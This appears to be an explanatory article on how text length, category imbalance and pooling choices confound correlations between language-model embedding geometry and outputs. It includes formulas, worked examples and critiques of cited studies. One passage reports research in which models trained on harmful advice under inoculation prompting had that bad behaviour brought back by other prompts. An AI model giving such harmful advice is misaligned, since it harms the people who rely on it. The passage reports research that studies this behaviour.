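# Confounds in geometric analyses of language model embeddings: length, category imbalance and aggregation

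## Embeddings, geometric measures and what a correlation with outputs can show

A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, usually thousands of entries long. Researchers measure the distances and angles between vectors, and how widely a set of them spreads, to learn how a model organises its input text. Many also compare these measurements with the model's outputs. A typical finding is a correlation between the similarity of prompts' vectors and the similarity of the responses.

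A correlation between embedding geometry and a model's outputs may reflect how the model works. It may also reflect the texts, since long prompts can differ from short ones both in their vectors and in the responses they get, and a topic with far more texts than the others can dominate the result. Or it may come from how the analyst counted and averaged pairs of texts. Deciding between these explanations first requires knowing exactly what went into the correlation.

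### How a text becomes a vector

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. Each of the model's layers in turn updates these vectors with information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether "river" or "loan" appears nearby. In the decoder-only models behind most chatbots, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A token's vector after a given layer is called its token state, or hidden state. A 50-token text in a 32-layer model has 1,600 token states.

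An embedding is a vector that represents a text or a token. It can come from a model's hidden layers or from a separate encoder, a model built to produce such vectors. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers get one vector per text by running the text through a model and then pooling its token states. If a three-token text has the states (1, 2), (2, 8) and (6, 2), last-token readout keeps only the final state, (6, 2), while mean pooling averages all three to give (3, 4).

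*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that the last token in a decoder-only model has received information from every token before it, so its state can serve as a summary, whereas averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. But *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that the performance of last-token embeddings drops sharply as the input gets longer, while that of mean-pooled embeddings declines less.

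The analyst must also choose a layer. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, averaged token states at the second-to-last layer because they considered the last one too specialised for the model's training task. There is no standard choice, and an analyst who tries 32 layers and two pooling methods has 64 chances to find a correlation.

### Cosine, norm and anisotropy

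Call the mean-pooled embedding above A = (3, 4), and add two more texts, B = (4, 3) and C = (−4, 3). The norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. All three vectors here have norm 5. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their norms:

cos(A, B) = (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and is 0 for a right angle. It does not depend on the vectors' norms. If B doubles to (8, 6), its cosine with A stays at 0.96, although the distance between them grows from 1.4 to 5.4. A similarity matrix contains the cosine of every pair.

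| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| B | 0.96 | 1 | −0.28 |
| C | 0 | −0.28 | 1 |

Geometric measures are numbers computed from embeddings, such as cosine, distance and norm. Others, such as effective rank and intrinsic dimension, describe a whole set of texts by estimating how many independent directions their embeddings fill.

Real embeddings tend to share a common direction instead of spreading evenly over all directions, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. This tendency is called anisotropy. For example, adding the same vector (20, 20) to A, B and C leaves the distances between them unchanged, but the three cosines become 0.999, 0.988 and 0.980, and their average rises from 0.23 to 0.99. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses both the average cosine and the norm of the mean vector divided by the mean of the norms.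 In the example, this ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.997.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly sampled words in three early language models. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. It differs just as much between encoders. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports averages of 0.3 to 0.5 for SBERT, a model built for comparing sentences, and extremely high averages for DeBERTa, a general-purpose model.

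So a raw cosine has no fixed meaning. A value of 0.95 means close similarity where random pairs average 0 and, as Ethayarajh points out, unusual dissimilarity where they average 0.99. He subtracted the random-pair average from each score. This makes layers comparable, but it cannot change a correlation within one layer because it shifts every cosine by the same amount. Subtracting the mean vector from every embedding before taking cosines can change it. In the example, this completely removes the (20, 20) shift.

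### Comparing geometry with outputs

Embeddings and outputs can't be compared entry by entry, because no entry of a vector corresponds to, say, a refusal. Neuroscientists had the same difficulty comparing brain recordings with computer models, and *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a way around it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar the items are to one another in each kind of data, then compares the two sets of similarities. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists comparing brain data with behaviour among the method's uses.

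For a language model, the analyst computes one similarity matrix from embeddings and another from outputs, takes the entries above the diagonal of each, and correlates the two lists. Say the model refuses A in 90% of attempts, B in 80% and C in 20%. If output similarity is one minus the difference in refusal rate, the pairs AB, AC and BC score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. Their cosines were 0.96, 0 and −0.28. The Pearson correlation between the lists is 0.93, but it is based on only three texts.

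Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared hidden states with outputs in eight models, using 5,000 English nouns. In their forced-choice task, a model saw a cue word with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related. Each noun's choices over many trials formed a profile, and the similarities between profiles formed the output matrix. Its correlation with the hidden-state matrix averaged 0.43 over models, layers and ways of extracting the states. When the models produced associations freely instead, the correlation was 0.18. A model's hidden-state matrix correlated much more strongly with the hidden states of the other models, at 0.74. Much of a model's geometry is therefore common to many models, so a correlation found in one model may not reveal anything specific to it.

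### The model as object, the encoder as instrument

In that experiment, the model's own hidden states are the object of study. Other researchers embed prompts or responses with a separate encoder, which they use only as a measuring instrument.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compares similarity in a model's hidden states with text similarity from a separate encoder, BGE. The researchers trained models on harmful advice together with a system prompt that openly called for malice. This method, inoculation prompting, keeps the bad behaviour rare when the prompt is absent, but other prompts can bring it back. To see which ones do, the researchers measured each prompt's similarity to the training context. In the smaller of two models, hidden-state similarity at the last token of the prompt had a rank correlation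 of 0.89 with the rate of bad behaviour, compared with 0.67 for BGE. In a second experiment, where the behaviour was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. The comparison somewhat favours the hidden states, since the researchers chose the layer by its correlation with behaviour and did not tune the encoder, but it is hard to attribute a gap as wide as the one for capitals to that difference.

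Embedding similarity is only a rough proxy for the similarity readers perceive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of model responses for similarity. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings of meaning (0.417) but not significantly with the ratings of form (0.140). Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same encoder gave a higher correlation with meaning (0.606). One pair with a cosine similarity of 0.852 got 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

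The encoder's vectors cannot cause the outputs of the model under study, because that model never receives them. At best, the vectors track some property of the text that also affects the outputs.

### Three claims of rising strength

"Geometry correlates with outputs" can mean at least three things. The *dataset claim* is that the two correlate among the texts in the dataset. If the calculation shows a correlation, this claim is true regardless of what caused the correlation.

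The *prediction claim* is that geometry predicts outputs on new texts. Schiekiera and colleagues tested a version of it in reverse, predicting geometry from behaviour. They split the vocabulary, fitted a regression on pairs of words from one part and predicted the hidden-state similarity of pairs from the other, so no test word had been used to fit the regression. Adding the model's behaviour to the baseline predictors (two sets of word embeddings and the other models' geometry) produced a small but real gain in the share of variance explained, from 0.569 to 0.587.

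The *model claim* is that the correlation arises from how the model represents texts and turns those representations into outputs, and would persist if the texts had different lengths or a different mix of topics. Predicting outputs successfully does not establish this. If long prompts have distinctive embeddings and are refused more often, embeddings will predict refusals on any new batch with the same pattern, but so would a token count. Both Schiekiera and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues describe their results as correlational and make no causal claim.

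There are also theoretical reasons for caution. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in a network's inputs allow functionally equivalent representations to have different similarity matrices. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) reports a related result for deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. In these networks, RSA reliably reflected shared function only when constraints on the representation forced a unique similarity matrix. Otherwise, the correlation drifted unpredictably. Large language models are nonlinear and more complex, but claims that their geometry reflects their behaviour also need evidence.

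### An invented study

The following study is fictitious, and its numbers are chosen for convenience. Its authors give a chat model 200 prompts in four categories.

| Category | Prompts | Typical length (tokens) | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 140 | 20 | 5% |
| Programming | 30 | 60 | 10% |
| Medical advice | 20 | 120 | 40% |
| Computer intrusion | 10 | 250 | 80% |

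They compute a mean-pooled embedding of each prompt from a middle layer of the model, sample 20 responses per prompt and record the share that are refusals. For each of the 19,900 pairs formed from the 200 prompts, they calculate the cosine similarity between the embeddings and the difference in refusal rate, and they find that pairs with higher similarity tend to have smaller differences. They conclude that prompts close together in embedding space receive similar responses, and that this shows how the model organises requests.

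The claim about the dataset is well supported, but the claim about the model is less secure because length and refusal rate rise together in the table, and category changes with them.

### Confounders, mediators and selection

Causal diagrams, in which an arrow means "influences", help to sort out the possibilities. A confounder influences both the geometric measure and the output, and so creates a correlation between them:

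geometric measure ← prompt length → refusal rate

Length fits this diagram if it changes the embeddings and the model also refuses longer prompts more often, perhaps because extra detail is more likely to include something that triggers a refusal. Geometry and refusal would then correlate even though no arrow connects them. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a real example, with human judgements in place of model outputs. It attributes the match between people's similarity judgements and the models' embeddings to concreteness, which distinguishes words like "hammer" from words like "justice" and affects both the judgements and the embeddings.

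Length can still be a confound when categories are balanced. Li and colleagues generated equal numbers of sentences for each combination of four verbs and four sentence patterns, and found that most models placed sentences with the same pattern closer together than sentences with the same verb. But sentence length varies with pattern. In the earlier psychology experiment that they imitated, "Michelle got the book" has four words and "Pat threw the keys onto the roof" has seven. Length could explain part of the closeness, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model with the least training data grouped the sentences by verb.

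A mediator is a step on the causal path:

category → hidden state → refusal rate

Here the model's hidden state encodes that the prompt is an intrusion request, and that state leads to the refusal. The correlation between geometry and refusal therefore comes from the model's own processing. Confounders need to be controlled for, but controlling for a mediator removes the effect under study. If the study compared the wording of responses instead of refusal rates, response length would lie between the hidden state and the wording, because refusals tend to be short. Holding it constant would then remove part of a genuine effect. Prompt length comes before the hidden state, so holding it constant makes sense.

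Category may be both a confound and a cause of refusal. It can be associated with a length or style that shifts the embeddings for reasons unrelated to refusal, and it can also be exactly what the model responds to. Mean pooling adds another complication, because a decoder-only model computes its next token from the state of the last token. A mean-pooled embedding summarises states that contribute to this computation, but the model does not use the average itself.

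Selection needs no common cause at all. It arises when both variables influence which texts enter the data:

geometric measure → inclusion ← refusal rate

In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, half have unusual embeddings and the model refuses half. The two properties are uncorrelated, so each of the four combinations has 25 prompts. An analyst drops the 25 that are neither unusual nor refused because they look uninformative. The model refused half of the unusual prompts that remain and all the ordinary ones, so the correlation between having an unusual embedding and being refused is now −0.5 instead of zero.

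## How text length changes embedding geometry

Prompt length can confound a correlation only if it changes the embeddings. With mean pooling it does, because averaging over more token states cancels more of what distinguishes one text from another but preserves what all texts share. The embeddings of long texts therefore become more similar even when the texts are unrelated. Length can also affect embeddings through the model's attention layers, through single coordinates that track the token count, and through the use of the last token's state as the embedding. Not all of these effects make long texts more similar.

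### What averaging does

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, describe each token state as a shared vector plus noise:

h = μ + σε

Here μ is the common direction behind anisotropy, ε is a random vector with d independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. Averaging n states leaves μ unchanged and divides the typical size of the noise by √n. Since the squared norm of ε is about d, the squared norm of the averaged noise is about σ²d/n.

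Now take two unrelated texts of m and n tokens. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors lie almost at right angles to each other and to μ, so the dot product of the two mean-pooled embeddings is about ‖μ‖² at any length. Their norms do depend on length, because the noise adds σ²d/m to one squared norm and σ²d/n to the other. Dividing the dot product by the norms gives

cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖²

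Here ρ is the squared size of one token's noise divided by the squared size of the shared vector. For two texts of n tokens each, the formula simplifies to n/(n + ρ). With ρ = 40, two unrelated texts have an expected cosine of 0.20 at 10 tokens, 0.50 at 40 and 0.80 at 160.

The formula gives a similarity of 0.40 for a 10-token text and a 160-token text, so the short text is closer to the long one than to another short one. Similarity rises with the length of each text, regardless of how well the two lengths match.

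The effect of length on the cosine depends on ρ. When both texts have length n, the slope of the cosine against the natural logarithm of n is ρn/(n + ρ)². The slope peaks at 0.25 when n = ρ and falls towards zero when ρ is much smaller or much larger than n. Doubling both texts from n = ρ raises the cosine by about 0.17.

| ρ | Cosine of two single tokens | 10 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens | Rise from 10 to 160 |
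|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1,600 | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

In the top row, the shared vector is strong enough that even short texts point in almost the same direction, while in the bottom row it has little effect even at 160 tokens. The second column can be used to roughly estimate ρ, because two single tokens have an expected cosine of 1/(1 + ρ). Ethayarajh's average cosine of about 0.6 for the middle layers of GPT-2 corresponds to a ρ of 0.67, which gives a predicted cosine between unrelated texts of 0.94 at 10 tokens and 0.996 at 160.

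Even a rise of 0.06 in the cosine can matter, because a correlation coefficient doesn't depend on scale. If differences in content change the cosine by only 0.01, length will dominate any correlation computed from the cosine.

Text length also affects distances and norms. The expected squared distance between two mean-pooled embeddings is σ²d(1/m + 1/n), which does not depend on μ, so distances shrink as texts get longer even in a model with no anisotropy. With ρ = 40, the norm of a mean-pooled embedding falls from 2.2‖μ‖ at 10 tokens to 1.1‖μ‖ at 160.

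The weakest assumption is that token states are independent draws. Tokens in a text about bread baking share a topic, and averaging over them doesn't remove that shared component. If each text has its own topic vector whose squared norm is a quarter of ‖μ‖², the cosine between long unrelated texts levels off at 0.80 instead of approaching 1. When neighbouring tokens resemble each other, their variation also averages out more slowly than the formula implies, so the effective length of a text is shorter than its token count.

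### The "Python proximity" experiments

Researchers had reported that code models represent other programming languages close to Python, as if Python were an internal intermediary. Mitra and Kumar suspected that length was responsible. They used HumanEvalPack, a set of 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and computed mean-pooled embeddings from the middle layers of four code models. For each problem, they calculated "Python proximity", or how much closer the solutions in other languages lie to the Python solution than to one another. They then regressed it on the ratio of the shortest to the longest token count, the range in depth of the programs' syntax trees, and the share of tokens the versions had in common.

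The length ratio alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance in Python proximity, depending on the model, and the other two predictors added almost nothing. The lowest figure, for Qwen2.5-Coder, had a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 67%.

They repeated the analysis with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares two sets of vectors without pooling them. In CodeLlama-7B, the variance explained by all three predictors fell from 72% to 13%, and the standardised coefficient of the length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. They also tested Mistral-7B, a general language model, on 442 English–French and 428 English–German sentence pairs. The table gives the share of variance that the length ratio explained in Python proximity and in the raw similarity scores, along with the average CKA.

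| Model and data | Python proximity (cosine) | Raw cosine | Raw CKA | Mean CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.72 | 0.76 | <0.001 | 0.65 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 0.75 | 0.79 | <0.001 | 0.52 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B, English–French | n/a | 0.23 | <0.001 | 0.9997 |
| Mistral-7B, English–German | n/a | 0.33 | 0.006 | 0.9997 |

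The last test used CLIP, a model that embeds captions and images in one space. It measured the cosine similarity between a single random-noise image and 400 captions of varying length. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in similarity when the caption embedding came from the final token, as it normally does in CLIP, and less than 1% with mean pooling.

Mitra and Kumar conclude that the languages do converge inside these models, but that the special position of Python and English came from the metric.

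### Checking the experiments against the formula

The association with length is strong and appears in all four code models. Python solutions were consistently the shortest, and Mitra and Kumar argue that this inflates Python's similarity to the other languages. Their formula implies that it lowers the similarity, because short texts keep more of their noise. If a problem takes 60 tokens in Python and 100 in each of the other languages, with ρ = 40, the expected cosine is 0.65 between Python and another language and 0.71 between two of the others.

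The regression matches the formula, not the verbal account. Its positive coefficient means that Python looked closest on problems where its solution was nearly as long as the others. Length can therefore help explain why Python's proximity varies from problem to problem, but in this model it can't explain why Python would look like a hub on average. If anything, correcting for length should make Python look more like a hub.

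The regression also doesn't hold content fixed. When the Java version is much longer than the Python version, the two programs may also differ more in what they state explicitly, which would lower their similarity independently of pooling. Syntax-tree depth and shared tokens only weakly control for this. Some of the 52–75% is probably due to length itself, but we can't tell how much from this design.

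The treatment of anisotropy has a second sign problem. Weak anisotropy means a small ‖μ‖ and therefore a large ρ, so methods that reduce anisotropy raise ρ. Mitra and Kumar instead say that these methods shrink the length effect by lowering ρ, and that CLIP has low anisotropy and a small ρ. Raising ρ can strengthen the effect, as in the first table, where moving from ρ = 1 to ρ = 40 increases the rise from 0.08 to 0.60. The effect shrinks again only if anisotropy falls much further. CLIP's flat result is consistent with either a very small or a very large ρ. It may also have another cause, because the formula assumes that both embeddings contain the same μ, and a caption and an image may not share one.

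Their synthetic test used 200 pairs of random sequences and no language model, with ‖μ‖ = 10, σ = 1 and d = 4,096. They fixed one length at 100 and varied the other from 100 to about 333. The derivation as they state it assumes that ‖μ‖ is much larger than σ√d, but here ‖μ‖ is 10 and σ√d is 64. The formula still holds, since it needs only that the noise vectors be nearly at right angles, and it predicts that the cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.79. But ρ is 41, which gives single tokens an average cosine of 0.02, while the paper describes modern models as often exceeding 0.5. If ‖μ‖ had been 640, which would meet the stated assumption, the predicted rise would have been less than 0.0001.

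The same test shows why the length ratio is a poor summary. As the second sequence grows, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.3 while the cosine rises, whereas in the code data the two were positively related. Both patterns follow from the formula, because the cosine depends on the length of each text, and the ratio rises or falls depending on which text gets longer.

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence from a newer one is indirect. In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) selected training documents to maximise a diversity score computed from the embeddings of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The selected documents averaged 827 tokens, compared with 1,230 in a random sample. This would be expected if the encoder produces similar embeddings for long texts, because choosing them would then add little diversity. When the researchers cut every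 text to at most 768 tokens before embedding it, the average original length of the selected documents rose to 1,136 tokens, so most of the preference for short documents disappeared.

Liu and Shu (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut the same Reddit comments to several lengths and found that the average cosine rose with length under DeBERTa and BGE but hardly moved under mpnet. BGE and mpnet were both trained to compare sentences, so such training doesn't guarantee that the average cosine will stay stable as length changes. The mpnet result also doesn't fit the formula, because its average cosine stayed near 0.14, and under the formula a cosine that low would grow almost in proportion to length.

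### What CKA measures, and when it fails

CKA starts from two tables with matched rows. In the code experiment, each row is a token that appears in both programs, and the columns are the entries of its hidden state. The calculation subtracts each column's mean, takes the dot product of every pair of rows within each table, and then computes the cosine between the two resulting lists of dot products. In matrix form, with K and L as the centred dot-product matrices,

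CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A score of 1 means that the tokens relate to one another in the same way in both programs, up to a change of scale. It resembles RSA, with dot products in place of cosines or correlations.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, explain that rotating a table or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but a general invertible linear map can change it, because it can stretch some directions more than others. Mitra and Kumar claim invariance to all such maps and count a shift along μ among them, although a shift is not a linear map. Centring removes a shift, but their printed equation has no centring step. They also describe their measure as not translation-invariant, which is true only of the uncentred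 version. Without centring, a strong μ makes all the dot products in both tables nearly equal, and the score approaches 1 for any two texts.

Mitra and Kumar's comparison also includes the RV coefficient, an older statistic for matching two tables. Its length coefficient was +0.51 and CKA's was −0.37, although Murphy and colleagues note that linear CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient. The two calculations must therefore have differed, perhaps in the centring or in the tokens they included, which makes the change of sign that Mitra and Kumar call their central result hard to interpret. The change of sign also doesn't show that Python is less similar to the other languages than they are to one another, because a slope describes how proximity varies with length, not its average level.

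Even properly centred CKA is unreliable with few rows. For two unrelated random tables with N rows and P columns each, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote reduces to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

Mitra and Kumar required at least three shared tokens per pair. With three tokens and 4,096 columns, the size of CodeLlama-7B's hidden state, unrelated tables score 0.999. Mistral's score of 0.9997, which Mitra and Kumar interpret as almost complete convergence between English and the other two languages, is barely higher. Real hidden states vary in far fewer directions than they have entries, so their chance level is lower, but it is also more sensitive to the number of tokens. With 50 effective directions, the formula gives a chance level of 0.93 for three tokens, 0.70 for 20 and 0.33 for 100. Longer texts tend to share more tokens, so greater length can lower standard CKA, whereas it raises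 mean-pooled cosine.

Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random numbers and brain recordings. They compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others of up to 250,000 columns, and standard CKA rose towards its maximum even though the tables were unrelated. When they shuffled brain responses so that they no longer matched the images people had seen, the standard score fell only slightly for one type of recording and not at all for the other. A debiased version, which corrects for the number of rows and columns, gave about zero in both tests. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to averaged token states raised standard CKA but not debiased CKA.

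Debiasing also has limits. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular corrected estimator can give arbitrarily low scores, even for perfectly aligned representations, when both the inputs and the features are small samples. This is a serious concern for brain recordings, which capture only a few of many neurons, and less of one for language models whose whole hidden state is available. Even then, three shared tokens are a very small sample of inputs.

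### Attention as a second cause

In addition to any averaging at the end, each attention layer in a transformer replaces a token's state with a weighted average over the tokens it can draw on, with positive weights that sum to 1. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a low-pass filter in signal processing, which keeps the constant part of a signal and dampens the variation. Repeated averaging of this kind leaves only what the tokens have in common.

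They argue on theoretical grounds that the filter gets stronger with length. If attention scores behave like random draws from a normal distribution, a longer text spreads the weights over more tokens, which lowers an upper bound on the variation that survives each layer. The variation itself could stay the same even if the bound falls, so the researchers also measured it in the final layer for texts of different lengths and found that it declined as length increased.

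This makes tokens within one text more alike. To conclude that different texts also become more alike, Zhou and colleagues must assume that the average word embedding is about the same in every long text. They support this assumption by averaging BGE's starting vectors before any attention layer, which isolates the effect of pooling. The cosine similarity between texts rose with length in all three of their document collections.

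An experiment designed to isolate attention compared a sequence that repeated one token with a sequence that repeated another. The cosine between their embeddings rose with length. Pooling alone cannot explain this rise, because averaging copies of one vector returns the same vector. The effect must therefore arise inside the network, through attention or position encoding.

BGE's accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 75.6% for texts under 100 tokens to 59.0% for texts of 400 to 500 tokens, and four other encoders also declined. Long reviews may be harder to classify regardless of geometry, but an intervention gives some support to the geometric explanation. Sharpening the attention weights, so that each token draws on fewer others, lowered the cosines between texts and improved average scores by 0.94% on a general embedding benchmark and by 1.10% on a long-document benchmark. These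 gains are small for a mechanism proposed as the main cause of the decline.

The theory covers encoders in which every token can attend to every other, and the proof requires all attention weights to be positive. In a decoder-only model, each token's attention weights on later tokens are zero, so the proof does not apply, though the same tendency may well exist there.

### Length or changes of subject?

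Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, dispute that length is the main reason embeddings draw together. They argue that the cause is variety of content, which is usually greater in long texts. To separate length from variety, they built longer texts by repeating one sentence up to ten times, joining consecutive sentences, or joining random sentences from the same corpus. They then measured the average distance between the resulting embeddings.

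In a corpus of scientific abstracts embedded with a large BGE model, repeating a sentence reduced the average distance only mildly. Joining consecutive sentences reduced it faster, and joining random ones reduced it about three times as much as repetition did. The contrast was sharper in retrieval, where each sentence's nearest neighbour in the original corpus almost always remained its nearest neighbour after repetition. After consecutive or random joining, this held only about 70% of the time at first, and less often as the texts grew.

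This is evidence against the idea that the number of tokens matters regardless of what they are. It is consistent with the pooling formula, which assumes that each new token adds independent noise. Ten copies of a sentence add no new noise, but ten random sentences add a lot, so the formula predicts roughly the ordering that Gao and colleagues found. It does not predict the mild concentration under repetition, which matches the repeated-token result of Zhou and colleagues and again suggests a cause inside the network.

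The mathematics also converges. Gao and colleagues prove that if k sentence embeddings of norm 1 have an average pairwise cosine distance of C, where cosine distance is one minus the cosine, their average lies at a mean cosine distance of

1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

from them. For ten sentences with C = 0.4, the result is 0.2, so the pooled embedding has an average cosine of 0.8 with its own sentences. With C = 0.1 it would be 0.95. Greater variety leaves the pooled embedding less like any of its parts.

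A second theorem shows that mixing each vector with randomly chosen others must reduce the average distance in a collection. But when distance is one minus the dot product, the reduction is at most (1 − S)/n, where n is the number of vectors and S is their average dot product. For 1,000 vectors with S = 0.5, the maximum reduction is 0.0005. Nearly all of the concentration comes from the shrinking norms, which raise the cosine while the dot products barely change, as in the pooling derivation.

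The way semantic shift is defined makes the dispute harder to settle on ordinary texts. Semantic shift is the average distance between all pairs of sentences multiplied by the *sum* of the distances between neighbouring ones. If neighbouring sentences are 0.4 apart and the overall average is 0.5, a five-sentence text has a shift of 0.8 and a ten-sentence text has 1.8. The measure therefore grows with length even when the variety per sentence is constant. The comparison of joining methods avoids this problem because all its texts have the same number of sentences. In ordinary texts, however, a correlation with semantic shift is partly a correlation with length.

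Token count is therefore an imperfect control. A 250-token prompt that repeats one line of an error log will behave like a much shorter prompt, while one that often changes subject will show close to the full pooling effect.

### Length in single coordinates

An embedding can also record length explicitly. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov et al., 2025) examined SONAR, an encoder whose 768-entry vectors a paired decoder turns back into text. Across 790 short texts, entry 654 had a correlation of −0.956 with the number of tokens. Length information helps the decoder end a reconstructed sentence in the right place, so it makes sense that training put this information into the vector.

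As a baseline, the researchers measured 100 random embedding entries and found an average absolute correlation of 0.20 with length. They treat this as ordinary background, but entries unrelated to length would average about 0.03 in a sample of 790. Much of the embedding, not only entry 654, therefore reflects length or something correlated with it.

Such a coordinate brings texts of similar length together and separates short texts from long ones. It therefore makes two 10-token prompts more similar, whereas under the pooling formula they are the least similar pair. How much it changes a cosine depends on its size relative to the other 767 entries, which a correlation coefficient doesn't measure.

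Not every encoder has a coordinate that clearly tracks text length. In *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, Foland (2025) tested all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and widely used sentence encoder, on 4,410 examples built from short paragraphs and their paraphrases. Foland correlated each coordinate with a text's length relative to its original paragraph. The correlations had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.2, and none exceeded 0.45 in absolute value. Foland concluded that no coordinate was demonstrably related to length.

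The result rules out a coordinate like SONAR's, but it doesn't show that the embedding contains no information about length. By chance alone, the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.015 for 4,410 independent texts, or 0.045 if each of the 490 original paragraphs counts only once. A spread of 0.2 is much larger than either. Many entries that each correlate weakly with length can together encode it quite accurately, and checking them one at a time will miss this. A better check would be a regression that predicts length from the whole embedding, tested on new texts.

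### Reading out the last token

The pooling formula does not apply when the embedding is the last token's state, because there is no final average. Length can still matter, however. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites findings that the last token's state depends heavily on the tokens near the end, which biases the embeddings of long texts. For example, two long prompts that contain different documents but end with the same question could have very similar embeddings. Two short prompts with that ending would still have different embeddings, because their distinctive words come only a few tokens earlier.

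In the CLIP test, last-token readout was more sensitive to length than mean pooling. Mitra and Kumar attribute this to the effect of a longer context on a single token's state, but they did not test that explanation. The test also used only one image and one small model, which is weak evidence for a general pattern. A decoder-only chat model starts its response from the last token's state, so an effect of length on that state may be part of how the model produces its output and not merely a flaw in the measurement.

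## How length links geometry to model outputs

Length creates a correlation between embeddings and outputs only if it is related to both. Its link to embeddings depends on the encoder and on how the researcher extracts the vector, and its link to outputs depends on the task. When both links exist, a short calculation gives the correlation that length alone can produce.

### The correlation that length produces alone

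Put a geometric measure G, an output O and the length L of each text on standard scales, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose G and O have nothing in common except length:

G = 0.6L + e

O = 0.5L + u

Here e and u stand for all other influences, which are uncorrelated with length and with each other. The correlation between G and O is the average of their product. Every term that contains e or u averages to zero, which leaves 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. In general, length alone produces

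r(G,O) = r(G,L) × r(L,O)

The partial correlation subtracts this product from the observed correlation and rescales the result by the variation that length leaves unexplained:

r(G,O | L) = (r(G,O) − r(G,L) × r(L,O)) / √((1 − r(G,L)²)(1 − r(L,O)²))

If the observed correlation is 0.35, the partial correlation controlling for length is 0.05/√(0.64 × 0.75), or about 0.07. With 200 independent texts, the raw correlation is about five standard errors from zero, and the partial correlation is only about one. Length can also hide a relationship. An observed correlation of zero would give a partial correlation of −0.43.

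### Why adjustment can leave part of the length effect

A partial correlation removes only the linear effect of length. Under the pooling formula with ρ = 40, unrelated texts of 10, 40, 160 and 640 tokens have expected cosines of 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.94. If a model refuses prompts of these lengths 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, the expected cosine and refusal rate both depend only on length, but their partial correlation controlling for token count is 0.999. Both curves flatten as texts get longer, so a straight line misses them in similar ways and the errors are correlated. Controlling for the logarithm of the token count solves the problem here, because it fits the refusal rates exactly and leaves no errors to correlate.

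Measuring length badly has a similar effect. Token count may not be the length that matters, since ten copies of a sentence change an embedding much less than ten different sentences do. If the recorded length has a correlation of 0.8 with the length that matters, the correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 shrink to 0.48 and 0.40, and their product is 0.19 instead of 0.30. Even if length is responsible for the whole observed correlation of 0.30, the partial correlation controlling for recorded length is then 0.13. More data makes this spurious correlation more statistically significant, and with 5,000 texts it is about nine standard errors from zero.

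### How well length predicts hallucination

The best evidence that length predicts outputs comes from work on hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. A hallucination detector scores each response, and researchers usually evaluate the detector by its AUC, the probability that a random hallucinated response scores higher than a random sound one (0.5 for guessing).

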